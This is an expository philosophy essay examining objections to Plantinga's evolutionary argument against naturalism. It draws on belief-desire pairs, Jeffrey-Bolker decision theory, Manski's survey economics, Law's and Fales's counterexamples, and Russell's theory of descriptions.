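In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's different theory, presented in *The Logic of Decision*, an agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker set out theorems in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) on when such probabilities and desirabilities exist and how far the agent's preferences determine them.

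In Jeffrey's theory, Paul and Hugo differ in their preferences about news. Paul would be just as happy to learn "the tiger is hungry and I flee" as "the tiger is tame and I flee", while Hugo would much prefer the second. However, preferences about news aren't the same as choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a kind of judgment that explains choices, so they can accept preferences about news as evidence. An observer who sees only what Paul and Hugo do doesn't have that evidence.

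Even with preferences about news, some freedom usually remains. Set the desirability of learning nothing at zero and pick a number c. Then change the probability and desirability of every proposition X as follows:

prob′(X) = prob(X) × (1 + c × des(X))

des′(X) = des(X) / (1 + c × des(X))

As long as 1 + c × des(X) is always positive, the new numbers rank all propositions in the same order. The product of probability and desirability stays the same, as it did with Hugo. Suppose Paul is watching a tiger that may leave, sleep or attack, and let c be one half.

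| News | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger leaves | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The tiger sleeps | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The tiger attacks | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |
| It leaves or sleeps | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| It sleeps or attacks | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |

A man with the new numbers is more hopeful than Paul and dreads an attack more, but he ranks all news in the same order as Paul. Mathematicians call such changes fractional linear transformations. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker distinguishes the cases where they arise from those where the probabilities are unique. For instance, if there is no limit to how good or how bad news can be, c must be zero, because any other value would make some probability negative.

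In the table, Paul thinks the three events are equally likely, while the other man thinks the tiger is more likely to leave than to attack. So they disagree about which events are more likely than others, as well as about exact probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain why this always happens in the full theory. The theory covers infinitely many propositions, and two probability functions that put all of them in the same order must be the same function.

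### Manski and the economists' data

In *Measuring Expectations*, the economist Charles Manski (2004) found a similar problem with ordinary beliefs in economic research. One of his examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder, who can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people want to be fair. But a selfish proposer may also offer half if she expects the responder to turn down anything less.

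Manski imagines proposers with two possible aims. Selfish ones care only about their own payoff, and fair ones maximize the product of the two payoffs. They also have three possible expectations about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $12 to share, his formulas give these offers:

| What the proposer expects | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| The chance rises from one half at $0 to certainty at $6 | $3 | $6 |
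| The chance rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| The chance rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. This underdetermination is weaker than the kind rescaling produces, because observing further choices could help tell the types apart. If the responder had no power to refuse, these selfish proposers would keep everything and the fair ones would still offer half. But researchers seldom have that much information about one person; they usually see many people make one decision each.

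Economists have often dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, so that only their preferences remain to be found. Manski considers that assumption implausible in many settings. A teenager who wants to know how much college will raise her income faces the same problem as the labor economists who study the question, and those economists disagree with one another. If the assumption is wrong, it can badly distort what researchers infer about preferences. For example, if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate the returns to schooling, and a researcher assumes that they take it into account, the researcher may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the returns at all. In Plantinga's dispute, the assumption would beg the question, because he and his critics disagree about whether evolved creatures have mostly true beliefs.

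Manski's remedy is to ask people for their expectations as probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. He also suggests letting people give a range when they can't honestly name a single number. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly included questions about expectations in surveys, such as the chances of losing a job or becoming a victim of crime.

Survey answers don't depend on how much a respondent cares about money in each state, so they avoid the trouble with Mr. Smith's bets. But answering is still a form of behavior, and the answers help only if respondents are sincere and mean by their words what the researcher means. Hugo could simply say that the tiger is probably tame. Relabeled Paul, alone in the grass, would say that he was petting the tiger, and a listener might reasonably wonder whether "petting" was his word for being alone.

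## Whether odd pairs keep working across varied situations

Relabeled Paul always makes the same choices as an ordinary man, because his beliefs, desires and perceptions all change together. Plantinga's Paul has only one or two odd ideas about a tiger and is presumably much like anyone else otherwise. Most critics of the tiger case grant that such ideas could save him once. But he will have to act on them again in other circumstances, and the critics think that would soon get him killed.

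### The details of a single escape

"Running away" is a loose description of what Paul has to do. He must pick a direction and keep going long enough, and he may need to crouch behind a rock and keep quiet. A man who thinks the tiger will kill him has a reason to do all of this, and to climb a tree if he can't outrun the tiger.

The Paul who thinks he is in a 1600-meter race has none of these reasons. He will stop after 1600 meters even if the tiger is close behind him. He won't hide, because a runner who hides loses the race. If he twists his ankle after fifty meters, he will probably give up and sit down.

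The Paul who wants to pet the tiger does run away from it. But he has no reason to be quiet and may well call to the tiger as he runs, and he would be glad if it caught up with him.

A defender of Plantinga can add to these stories. Perhaps Paul thinks the rules of the race require runners to hide silently whenever the starting signal comes near. This new false belief fixes one detail, but only because it matches a fact about how people escape from tigers. For Paul to escape as well as an ordinary man would, his false beliefs about the rules would have to match many such facts.

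McNabb (2015), in *Defeating Naturalism*, considers a similar objection, that Paul needs adrenaline to outrun a tiger and wanting to pet a cat wouldn't release it. McNabb, who defends Plantinga, answers that natural selection could have connected emotions to the body differently, so that depression released adrenaline, for example. Even if it could have, the adrenaline would help Paul escape only if he tended to be depressed when predators were near.

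### The petting pair on other days

Suppose a defender specifies every detail of Paul's first escape, and Paul keeps the same beliefs and the same wish to pet tigers afterward.

Suppose Petting Paul is thirsty, and a tiger is asleep beside the only waterhole. An ordinary man would wait at a distance, or creep to the far bank if he couldn't wait any longer. Paul runs away at first. When his thirst becomes stronger than his wish to pet the tiger, he comes back, and he has no reason to be careful. A defender of the odd pair could make Paul's wish to pet tigers exactly as strong as an ordinary man's fear of them, so that both men gave in to thirst at the same moment, but only the ordinary man would approach the water quietly.

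On another day a tiger chases Paul's child. An ordinary father would shout, throw stones or snatch the child up. Paul believes that the tiger is a friendly cat and that his child is petting it the right way, by running away from it, so he has no reason to interfere. He wants to pet the cat too, so he runs away himself. He survives, but his evolutionary fitness also depends on whether his child does.

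Then Paul meets a tame dog and wants to pet it. If he believes that running away is the way to pet animals in general, he will run from the dog too, and he will never keep one. If he believes it only about tigers, he won't run from the dog, but he will need the same odd belief about lions, bears and wolves to escape them. He would then run from dangerous animals and approach harmless ones, so he would be able to tell the two apart very well, whatever he called them. Lemos (2003), in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology*, accepts that creatures could get by with many false beliefs, but argues that they would at least have to distinguish danger from safety and food from what isn't food.

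After each escape, Paul can also see that he hasn't petted the tiger, since unlike relabeled Paul he has no matching errors of perception that would hide this. If he gives up on petting tigers, he has no reason left to run. He can keep running only if he is unable to learn from failure, and then he will also keep fishing in an empty pond.

The Paul who wants a tiger to eat him does no better. He runs from one tiger to look for another that is more likely to eat him, so he presumably spends much of his time looking for tigers.

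Fábiková argues that nothing ties the beliefs in these examples to the desires that go with them. The beliefs are therefore adaptive only by chance, and they stop being adaptive once Paul's desires change. She also reports that, for the philosopher William Ramsey, a better example would have to describe a mechanism that could have evolved, produces mostly false beliefs, and is adaptive. Fábiková thinks the tiger case meets none of these three conditions, mainly because it doesn't describe a mechanism.

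### Freddy and the rock

So far Paul has acted on his odd beliefs directly. People also combine beliefs to reach new ones, and the philosopher Evan Fales argued that this makes false beliefs much more dangerous. In a story that Lemos quotes, a caveman called Freddy is carrying a heavy rock he believes is light and soft. He also believes that a blow from something light and soft will kill a puff adder, so when he nearly steps on one, he drops the rock on it and survives.

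Freddy's reasoning has this form:

1. This rock is light and soft. (False)
2. Something light and soft will kill an adder if it hits it. (False)
3. So this rock will kill the adder if it hits it. (True)

The reasoning is valid, but that guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true. Here the second error happened to cancel the first.

Freddy picks up the rock, walks on and meets an angry warthog. He still thinks the rock is light, and also thinks dancing on something light keeps warthogs away. So he puts the rock down in front of the charging animal and does a two-step on it. Fales concludes that "there are no effective algorithms connecting false belief to appropriate action".

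Fales's story shows that Freddy's error about the rock needs a different second error to offset it each time he acts on it, and that nothing in his way of thinking supplies the right one. It doesn't show that his errors had to kill him, because Fales could just as easily have given him a lucky false belief about warthogs, such as that they run away from anyone who climbs a tree. Nunley, explaining Fales's objection, gives a simpler case with only one error. A man who thinks the rock is soft may not protect his head when someone throws it at him.

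The risk of acting on false beliefs grows quickly with repetition. Suppose Freddy has a 90 percent chance of avoiding harm each time he relies on one. If these chances are independent, his chance of getting through fifty such occasions unharmed is about 0.5 percent. This result depends heavily on independence, as do Plantinga's own calculations. If the errors were related so that they always cancelled out, Freddy could rely on them safely all his life.

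According to Nunley, Fales therefore asked Plantinga to describe a procedure that would repeatedly combine false beliefs to produce suitable behavior. If the procedure relied on destructive desires, Plantinga would also have to explain how those desires could have evolved. That would be difficult, because a wish to die is fatal to a creature with true beliefs about what kills it, and a belief that food is deadly is fatal to a creature that wants to live. Each would have to spread through a population in which the other was already common.

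*Plantinga Redux*, a paper meant to revive Plantinga's argument, concedes in its abstract that Fales's objection undermines the original version and that any new version must overcome it. Plantinga answered Fales with another case like the one about witches, in which all of a creature's beliefs contain the same error.

### Desires must fit a whole mechanism

Law develops Fales's worry into an argument about selection. He grants that evolution might give a species innate beliefs that tigers are cuddly and that running away is the way to pet them, along with an innate desire to pet them. But creatures form most of their beliefs by reasoning, remembering and perceiving. If those mechanisms were unreliable, selection would have to produce desires that led to adaptive behavior when combined with any of the resulting beliefs, including ones no ancestor had held.

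Law starts with a common reasoning mistake called affirming the consequent. Someone who makes it reasons that if P is true then Q is true, that Q is true, and that P must therefore be true. In his example, every member of a species tends to reason this way, and two of them think about jumping out of planes.

One person knows that if jumping out of planes is dangerous, jumping out of balloons is too. He learns that jumping out of balloons is dangerous and concludes that jumping out of planes is dangerous. Another person knows that if jumping out of planes without a parachute is safe, jumping with one is too. He learns that jumping with a parachute is safe and concludes that jumping without one is safe.

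If both want to live, the second jumps and dies. If both want to die, the second stays in the plane because he thinks jumping wouldn't hurt him, but the first jumps. The mistake leads to true conclusions as well as false ones, so any desire that keeps one of them alive will kill the other.

### The hominid who wants to die

Perhaps this mixture causes the trouble, and a mechanism that was always wrong would be easier to correct. Law tests this idea with counter-induction, the habit of expecting unobserved cases to be the opposite of observed ones.

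Two hominids see that others who eat stay alive and those who stop die. Hominid A reasons normally and concludes that eating will keep him alive. Hominid B reasons counter-inductively and concludes that eating will kill him. If A wants to live and B wants to die, both eat. So far Plantinga seems to be right, because B's odd desire makes up for his false belief.

But B also has to get the food. He wants it because he wants to die and thinks that eating will kill him. He sees that hominids who hunt and forage have food and that the others have none, but concludes that he will get food if he *doesn't* hunt. He therefore stays at home to wait for it, and probably starves.

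The obvious repair is to give B back his desire to live, but this doesn't help either.

| What B wants | When food is in front of him | When he would have to hunt for it |
|---|---|---|
| To die | He eats it, because he thinks it will kill him | He stays at home, because he thinks that will bring him food |
| To live | He refuses it, because he thinks it will kill him | He hunts, because he thinks that will keep him from getting food |

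If B wants to live, he hunts keenly but does not eat what he kills, so he starves. Each version of B gets one decision right and the other wrong.

In the table, whether B does the right thing depends on what he wants and how many inverted beliefs his plan involves. Let k be the number of inverted beliefs, and let d be 1 if B wants to die and 0 if he wants to live. When each step is a choice between two options, B does the right thing if k + d is even and the wrong thing if it is odd. Eating involves one inverted belief and hunting in order to eat involves two, so B gets one of them wrong whether he wants to live or die. If B also had to make a spear before he could hunt, k would be 3 for making the spear. If he wanted to die, he would make the spear but not hunt with it.

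This is compatible with the proof that relabeling an agent's outcomes leaves every choice unchanged. The proof shows that a suitable set of false beliefs exists, but some of the links in that set have to stay true. For instance, a man who wants to die will hunt if he wrongly thinks hunting will leave him without food but rightly thinks going without food will kill him. Counter-induction can't produce this combination, because it inverts both links. Even this man would refuse to eat what he caught, unless he also thought his hands were empty.

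### Memory and perception

Law argues that a bad memory would cause a similar problem. Suppose a hominid learns that she will live if she eats and die if she doesn't, but later remembers these facts the wrong way round. A desire to die would make her refuse food before her memory failed and eat afterwards. No single desire suits both her original belief and the one she later remembers.

Perceptual errors can be random or follow a pattern. With random errors, a hominid who meets a tiger might see nothing the first time, then a rabbit, then a chair, then a side of beef. No desire could reliably make him run from all of these.

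Someone whose errors follow a pattern might mistake every tiger he meets for a rabbit. A strong desire to run away from rabbits would then save him. But he would also run from real rabbits and miss many meals, unless he mistook them for something else he liked to eat.

Law thinks patterned errors become very hard to manage as behavior gets more complicated. In his example, a group of hominids can reach food only by crossing a narrow ledge guarded by a poisonous snake. One has to distract the snake while another crawls along the ledge and jumps over the snake at the right moment. Law tries to invent false beliefs that would produce this behavior. Perhaps the hominid on the ledge thinks he is following a white line toward a little man with a tickle stick, that he has to jump after fifteen seconds, and that the best way to be tickled is to eat the stick. If he also loves being tickled, he gets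 the food, but Law points out that nobody has distracted the snake.

Next time, the food is on the far side of a chasm, and the group has to lay a tree trunk across it. Law says that the belief about the white line would now send them over the edge. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the mechanism makes patterned errors and could produce one fiction at the ledge and another at the chasm. For example, the group might now believe that the little man likes visitors to bring him a log.

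To produce a suitable fiction each time, however, the mechanism would have to register the width of the ledge, when the snake looked away and the length of the trunk, and then turn this accurate information into a story that led to the same movements. Law says that he can't think of a mechanism that would do this in general, and that anyone who believes there are many should describe some. His failure to imagine one doesn't prove that none exists, but it matters that working mechanisms are hard to think of, because Plantinga's case rests on how easily odd pairs come to mind.

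Law makes a related point about mechanisms that are only partly wrong, such as one that gets the shapes of objects right but their positions systematically wrong. He suggests that the most obvious way for this to evolve is for accurate perception to come first, and for position-scrambling to come later along with new desires that compensate for it. But the scrambling would bring no advantage, because accurate perception would already produce good behavior. He adds that creatures with a good memory and sound reasoning might notice the errors in what they saw and correct for them.

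### Adding a desire for each situation

A defender can answer all these cases by giving the creature another desire whenever its beliefs would otherwise make its behavior maladaptive. Petting Paul could want to carry his child whenever a big cat is near. B could love hunting for its own sake, and so hunt even though he expects no food from it.

Odd pairs can require many separate desires. An ordinary man's wish to stay alive is enough for all his meetings with tigers, because he also has beliefs about which of them are dangerous and what to do. Suppose a tiger may be asleep, eating or hunting, Paul may be alone or with his child, he may or may not be thirsty, and it may be day or night. That makes 24 combinations, and many of them could need a different desire to correct his behavior. Each new desire may also make him act badly in other situations. If Paul wants to carry his child whenever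 a big cat is near, he will go back for a child who is already safe in a tree.

*quote of day* (exapologist, 2018) reproduces a passage from the philosopher Omar Mirza's dissertation that illustrates this point. Mirza pictures every possible cognitive system that produces mostly false beliefs as a point on a plane, at which someone throws a dart at random. He thinks the dart would almost certainly miss the systems whose errors canceled out well enough to make them about as adaptive as reliable ones, because much more can go wrong with unreliable faculties. Like Plantinga's list of odd pairs, though, the image concerns how many such systems are possible, not how likely evolution is to produce one.

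Another problem is that the beliefs affect behavior less and less as desires are added. If B hunts because he loves hunting, his false belief about where food comes from no longer guides him. But B also has counter-inductive beliefs about the parts of hunting, such as following tracks and staying downwind, so he will need to love each of those for its own sake. In the end he would have a separate desire for nearly every movement, and his beliefs about what leads to what would hardly affect his behavior.

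New situations are even harder because selection can favor a special desire only if the situation that calls for it has come up often enough to affect who had offspring. Suppose Paul's tribe moves north and meets bears for the first time. An ordinary man who sees a bear kill a deer will conclude that bears are dangerous and keep away because he already wants to stay alive. A creature with a separate correction for every known danger has none for bears. Law considers this a serious problem because reasoning is useful largely for dealing with new situations.

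Surviving may not be enough either. Lemos imagines birds that take every noise except birdsong as a sign of danger and fly away. They can live like this if they get enough quiet time to eat and mate. But if a mutation made some birds better at recognizing real danger, those birds would have more time to feed, and their descendants would probably take over. Similarly, a patched-up Paul would have to do about as well as neighbors who knew tigers were dangerous.

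### The best answer for Plantinga's side

Law's claim that no set of desires would work depends on desires staying fixed, but real desires change. People want water when they are thirsty and stop wanting it once they have drunk enough. Suppose B wants to die whenever he has food in front of him and wants to live whenever he has none. He would then hunt, because he thinks hunting will keep deadly food away from him, and he would eat what he caught, because he thinks it will kill him. Both decisions would help him survive, although both beliefs are false.

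This needs only one simple switch, which the sight of food could operate. If B had to make a spear first, his desires would have to switch again when he had no spear. In general, they would have to switch whenever the number of steps between him and his meal changed from odd to even. So something in B would have to accurately track how far he had got.

Defenders of Plantinga can reply that whatever tracks B's situation needn't be a belief. Nunley explains that Plantinga distinguishes beliefs from "indicators", states that vary reliably with something in the world. A thermometer is an indicator, and so is the part of the brain that registers body temperature and triggers sweating. Plantinga would even say that a football player dodging tacklers has no time to form beliefs. So B might have excellent indicators that switch his desires at the right moments and still have mostly false beliefs.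 The content of those beliefs would still cause his behavior, since he eats *because* he thinks the food will kill him.

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, object to Plantinga's use of indicators. They agree that a creature can survive without any beliefs, as bacteria do, but deny that this shows a creature whose beliefs direct its actions can survive with false ones. They compare beliefs to wings. Most organisms live well without wings, but most birds need theirs because their ancestors came to depend on flight.

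The comparison shows that a creature can come to depend on its beliefs, but not that only true beliefs will serve it well. That second claim has to be argued from cases like Freddy's and B's. Boudry and Vlerick can't simply rule out B, with his switching desires, as a counterexample, because his beliefs direct his actions and he eats well.

This B needs a lot of machinery: accurate indicators, a way of forming beliefs that gets things backwards, and a switch that uses the first to correct the second. He would behave just as well with fewer parts if the indicators controlled his actions directly, or if he formed true beliefs from them. Law's question about scrambled perception applies here too, since it's hard to see what advantage the extra parts would bring. Creatures like B are therefore unlikely, but not impossible, because evolution does sometimes leave bodies with clumsy arrangements.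 Law says he has only sketched reasons for thinking that reliable faculties are probable on this branch of Plantinga's argument, and hasn't established it.

The objections are strongest against the kind of example Plantinga gave, an isolated odd pair in a creature whose desires stay the same. Such a pair could still last if the situation hardly varied, for instance if Paul's people met tigers only in open grassland, and never when they were thirsty or had children to think about. But a few such pairs wouldn't make a creature unreliable. Once odd pairs have to cover much of its life, the missing details, new situations and further inferences all count against them.

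The objections are much weaker against a single error that affects all of a creature's beliefs but none of its desires. A man who thinks every tiger is a dangerous witch still waits at the waterhole, rescues his child and keeps away from the next tiger.

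## False beliefs that stay adaptive in every situation

Plantinga offers two variants of the man who believes every plant and animal around him is a witch. One is "a sort of early Leibnizian" who thinks everything is conscious. (The German philosopher Leibniz held that the world consists of countless mind-like units.) The other is an animist, who thinks everything is alive.

By itself, such a mistake would be one false belief among many true ones. Someone who believes in witches can still know that an oak is tall. Plantinga therefore adds that Paul's mistake is part of every way he refers to things. Paul can't think that the oak is tall, only that the oak witch is tall. If there are no witches, Plantinga counts that belief as false, along with everything else Paul believes about plants and animals.

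Some of these mistakes spoil fewer beliefs than others.

| What Paul thinks | Beliefs the mistake can make false | Beliefs it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is conscious | Those about stones, rivers and trees | Those about people and, presumably, tigers |
| Everything is alive | Those about stones, rivers and clouds | Those about people, animals and plants |
| The plants and animals nearby are witches | Those about plants and animals | Those about stones, rivers and clouds |

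In the first two rows, Paul's belief about the tiger would be true, since the tiger really is alive and presumably conscious.

Plantinga later gave an example without these gaps, which Lemos quotes at length. Some naturalists, including the biologist E. O. Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse, have argued that belief in God is false but adaptive. Plantinga supposes that naturalism is true and imagines a tribe who believe that God created everything except himself. They can refer to things around them only as creatures, meaning things God created. A member of the tribe thinks about "the tiger creature approaching me" or "the tree creature before me", and all his beliefs are about things he describes this way.

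### Russell's theory of descriptions

To make these beliefs false, Plantinga stipulates that the tribe's descriptions work the way the British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought descriptions work. A definite description is a phrase, such as "the tallest man in Boston", that is meant to fit exactly one thing. On Russell's theory, someone who says "The tallest man in Boston is wise" also asserts that there is such a man, rather than just picking him out as a name would. The sentence is short for "There is exactly one tallest man in Boston, and he is wise."

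In general, "The F is G" means:

There is exactly one F, and it is G.

If nothing is F, the first half is false, so the whole sentence is false. On Russell's theory, "The present king of France is bald" is false because France has no king.

The tribesman's belief about the tiger comes out false in the same way:

1. He believes that the tiger creature approaching him is dangerous.
2. A tiger creature is a tiger that God created.
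3. So his belief means that there is exactly one tiger that God created and that is approaching him, and that it is dangerous.
4. If naturalism is true, God created nothing, so there is no such tiger.
5. The first half of the belief is therefore false, and so is the whole belief, however dangerous the real tiger is.

Plantinga also requires all the tribe's beliefs to be singular, with a description as the subject. He needs this because, if God created nothing, some other sentences about creatures would be true. "There is no tiger creature in the cave" would be true even with a tiger in the cave, and "All tiger creatures are dangerous" would be true because standard modern logic counts any claim about all members of an empty class as true. Under Plantinga's rule, the tribesman must instead think that the cave creature before him is free of tiger creatures. This is false whether or not the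 cave is safe, because there is no cave creature.

### How the error cancels out

A tribesman finds a tiger asleep by the waterhole. He thinks that the tiger creature is easy to wake, and that the far bank creature is a safer place to drink. An ordinary man would think the same things without the word "creature". The tribesman's false beliefs would lead him to creep round to the far bank, just as the ordinary man's true beliefs would.

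This works in every situation because the tribesman also believes that God created everything around him. For him, "the tiger approaching me" and "the tiger God created that is approaching me" must therefore describe the same animal. The tribesman can infer anything about the tiger creature that an ordinary man can infer about the tiger. He doesn't need a new false belief or a special desire for each situation, and unlike relabeled Paul, he doesn't need altered perceptions.

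Freddy's mistake about the rock was more likely to cause him trouble because a rock's behavior depends on its weight. The tribesman's conclusions about where to drink don't depend on who made the tiger.

He is also unlikely to discover his mistake by trial and error because, unlike Petting Paul's mistake or the scrambled perceptions Law describes, it doesn't lead to any failures he could notice. Law's cases of counter-induction and faulty memory don't apply to it either, which fits Law's own admission that he hasn't refuted this line of argument.

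These false beliefs stay adaptive only if the believer draws no practical conclusions from the error. A man who thinks deer are witches may be afraid to eat one, and a man who thinks flint is conscious may not want to strike it. If a tribesman thinks God sends tiger creatures to test his faith, he may kneel instead of running. Plantinga can specify that his creatures draw no such conclusions. But then the false part of each belief can't affect their decisions, which suggests that the rest of the belief is guiding their behavior.

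### Ramsey and what the description picks out

Russell's theory became part of the example in response to an objection from Ramsey. According to Fábiková, Ramsey suggested analyzing Paul's descriptions with a causal theory of reference, associated with the American philosopher Saul Kripke. On such a theory, a word can refer to a thing because the thing is connected in the right way to people's use of the word, so a speaker can talk about the thing while having many false beliefs about it.

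Suppose a sailor who thinks whales are fish shouts, "The giant fish ahead is going to hit us!" A whale ahead is going to hit them, so the helmsman should turn the ship whether or not what the sailor said is true. On Russell's theory it is false, because there is no giant fish ahead. On a causal theory it is true, because the whale caused the shout and the sailor was talking about the whale, although he was wrong about what kind of animal it was.

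On this view, a tribesman who sees a tiger and thinks "the tiger creature is dangerous" is thinking about the tiger. The tiger is dangerous, so his belief is true. He is mistaken only in other beliefs, such as the belief that God made the tiger.

Kripke developed his theory for names, and extending it to descriptions takes a further argument. A follower of Russell could say that the sailor's sentence is literally false, but that his shipmates understand what he means because they can see the whale. Ramsey's objection therefore depends on a disputed view about language.

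In reply to Fales, Plantinga answers causal theories another way. He points out that even if a tree causes a thought in such a way that the thought is about the tree, the thought can still be false, as when someone takes a beech for an elm. This is right, but it doesn't help with the tribe, because Plantinga says that for their beliefs to be adaptive they only have to "ascribe the right properties to the right 'creatures'". If "the tiger creature" picks out the tiger and the tiger is dangerous, nothing is left to make the belief false, so Plantinga has to rely on Russell.

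Plantinga can decide how his imaginary tribe's descriptions work. But suppose a second tribe has the same eyes, brains and habits, and its descriptions work as Ramsey suggests. Both tribes say "the tiger creature is dangerous" on the same occasions and run at the same moment. By Plantinga's measure, the first tribe's faculties are unreliable and the second tribe's may be very reliable. It would be strange to tell the second tribe to trust its eyesight and the first not to, when the tribes differ only in how their phrases refer.

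### Thinking "that's dangerous"

Lemos objects that early humans probably didn't think in descriptions such as "creature of God". He expects their beliefs were more like "That's dangerous", "That's food" and "That's a possible mate". Someone who thinks "That's dangerous" takes no position on whether God made the thing, so the belief is true if the thing is dangerous. Lemos adds that identifying something as a creature of God takes more sophisticated thought than he would attribute to such early ancestors.

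He gives no direct evidence about what early humans thought, and Plantinga's argument concerns imaginary creatures on another planet. But those creatures also evolved, and we can reasonably expect simple thoughts to come before theological ones. The tribe's ancestors would then have been able to think "that's dangerous" before anyone could think about divine creation. For Plantinga's example to work, their descendants would have to lose this ability, and it is hard to see what they would gain by losing it.

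Plantinga might reply that faculties reliable for those ancestors needn't be reliable in a different environment. Lemos answers that people have kept the same basic abilities and use them to learn new distinctions. His example is telling a packet of candy from a packet of pills, which no early human had to do.

Fábiková finds the tribe's language implausible. In the version with witches, Paul can say "that witch is blooming", so he has the word "that", but he can't say "that is blooming". She would like at least a partial example from a real language, such as one whose speakers can refer to things only by description, or one without general statements.

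The creature version drops "that" but keeps "me". When the tribesman thinks of "the tiger creature approaching me", he seems to refer to himself without using a description. If he can do that, he should also be able to think "I am thirsty", which would often be true. Plantinga excludes this thought by requiring every belief to have a description as its subject. He could replace "me" with a description such as "the hungriest hunter creature in the valley", but a man who had forgotten that he was the hungriest hunter wouldn't know to run.

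The lack of general statements may be a smaller problem. A child who sees a tiger creature kill a goat creature could learn to expect the next tiger creature to be dangerous without forming a belief about all tigers. His mother would find it harder to warn him in advance. Plantinga could let her say "all tiger creatures are dangerous" if he also stipulated that "all" implies "there are some", as many logicians once assumed. Her warning would then be false but would still protect the child.

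Fábiková also points out that the tribe can't question the shared part of its descriptions. "The tiger creature is not a creature" would be a contradiction, and the tribe can't even ask whether God made the tiger, because it has no other way to refer to it. Russell's theory does allow a denial. "It is not the case that the tiger creature is a creature" can mean that there is no single tiger creature, which is true if God created nothing. But Plantinga's rule excludes this sentence too, because it isn't a singular sentence with a description as its subject.

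This objection shows that Plantinga has to rule out many ordinary thoughts by stipulation. People who are otherwise "cognitively gifted" and can reason about God must be unable to think "that's dangerous", "I am thirsty" or "there may be no tiger creatures". The objection doesn't show that the tribe would die out, since being unable to question where tigers come from wouldn't get anyone eaten. Fábiková concludes that the example describes something conceivable without showing that it could probably have evolved.

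Nunley defends Plantinga's argument but calls this its most vulnerable part. He says it isn't clear that people often use descriptions this way, and that showing such beliefs are possible doesn't show they are likely. He still wouldn't put the probability that our faculties are reliable above one half here, because one can imagine far more false descriptions than true ones that would lead to any given adaptive act. That inference has the same weakness as counting odd belief-desire pairs.

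### The part of the belief that is true

Suppose everything the tribesman believes about the tiger is false, as Plantinga stipulates. The tribesman still gets a great deal right. His false belief that exactly one tiger creature is approaching him and that it is dangerous implies that a dangerous tiger is approaching him. This is true, even if Plantinga's rule prevents him from ever thinking it separately.

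A false belief can easily have a true consequence. For example, the belief that the moon is a large cheese implies that the moon exists. The important question is whether the true part of a belief makes the behavior successful, and one can test this by changing one part of the belief at a time.

If the tribesman comes to think the tiger is a witch instead of something God created, he still runs. If he comes to think the tiger creature is tame, he may stay and be killed. "The tiger creature is dangerous" and "the tiger creature is tame" are both false on Russell's theory, for the same reason, but only the first keeps him alive. The true part of that belief, that tigers are dangerous, explains his escape even though the belief as a whole is false.

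According to a review of *Naturalism Defeated*, Ramsey argued similarly that the best explanation of how creatures find food and avoid predators is that they have accurate beliefs about, or "maps" of, where things are, how they are moving and what they are like. The tribesman has such a map, but he also believes that God made every object on it. The reviewer reports that Plantinga replied mainly by doubting whether a naturalist can say that the content of beliefs causes behavior at all. Plantinga cannot use that reply here, because the tribesman example belongs to the part of his argument that assumes content does cause behavior.

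The tribe's mistake in the creature example stays adaptive in every situation, but only because it doesn't affect what they do about tigers. Petting Paul's mistake in the original tiger case does affect what he does, which is why it stops being adaptive when his circumstances change.

Plantinga can correctly reply that a belief with one false part is still false, and by his definition a creature with mostly false beliefs has unreliable faculties. But the example also shows how much his measure depends on the way a mistake is divided among beliefs. Suppose three tribes each know 100 facts about 100 different things around them, and each tribe wrongly thinks that God made them all.

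| Where the mistake appears | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside every belief, as in "the tiger creature is dangerous" | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| In a separate belief about each thing, as in "the tiger is dangerous" and "God made the tiger" | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| In one general belief that God made everything | 100 | 1 | 99% |

The three tribes know the same facts, make the same mistake and can live equally well. Only the third tribe is reliable by Plantinga's standard, which requires three true beliefs for every false one. If naturalism is true, the many real people who believe that God made everything are probably closest to the third tribe, since they can think about a tiger without thinking about who made it.

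One could avoid this by dividing reliability by subject, as Fitelson and Sober do in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments*. All three tribes would then be reliable about where tigers are and what they do, but unreliable about where tigers came from. Fitelson and Sober also note that many cognitive scientists think human reasoning follows rules of thumb that lead to systematic error.

Plantinga might still be able to use a narrower conclusion. If all of a creature's beliefs can contain a mistake about the origin of things without affecting its survival, then survival is poor evidence that its beliefs about such matters are true. Naturalism is itself a belief about such matters. A naturalist who trusts her eyes when she sees a tiger could still wonder whether evolution gives her any reason to trust her views about God.

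Lemos replies that people don't need a separate faculty for abstract subjects. He thinks science and mathematics refine and extend the same basic principles of reasoning that helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger. This may explain how a species that evolved to avoid tigers could discover truths that were of no use to its ancestors. But the tribe could have the same principles of reasoning and still believe that God made the tiger. To find out that they were wrong, its members would need to be able to ask the question and have some evidence about it.

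## Whether a creature could have the beliefs the case assigns

Readers accept Plantinga's account of what Paul believes as they would accept a novelist's account of a character. But if Paul were a real creature, some fact about him would have to make his belief about petting tigers rather than escaping from them. That fact presumably includes how he behaves, and if so, nobody can assign him just any beliefs while leaving all his behavior unchanged.

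### Animals with one response

When a toad strikes at a cockroach, fine hairs at the rear of the cockroach's body detect the puff of air pushed ahead of the strike, and the cockroach runs away. The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls a mechanism like this, which links one signal to one response, a detection system. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, explains Sterelny's account and adds that perhaps no real animal is quite so simple.

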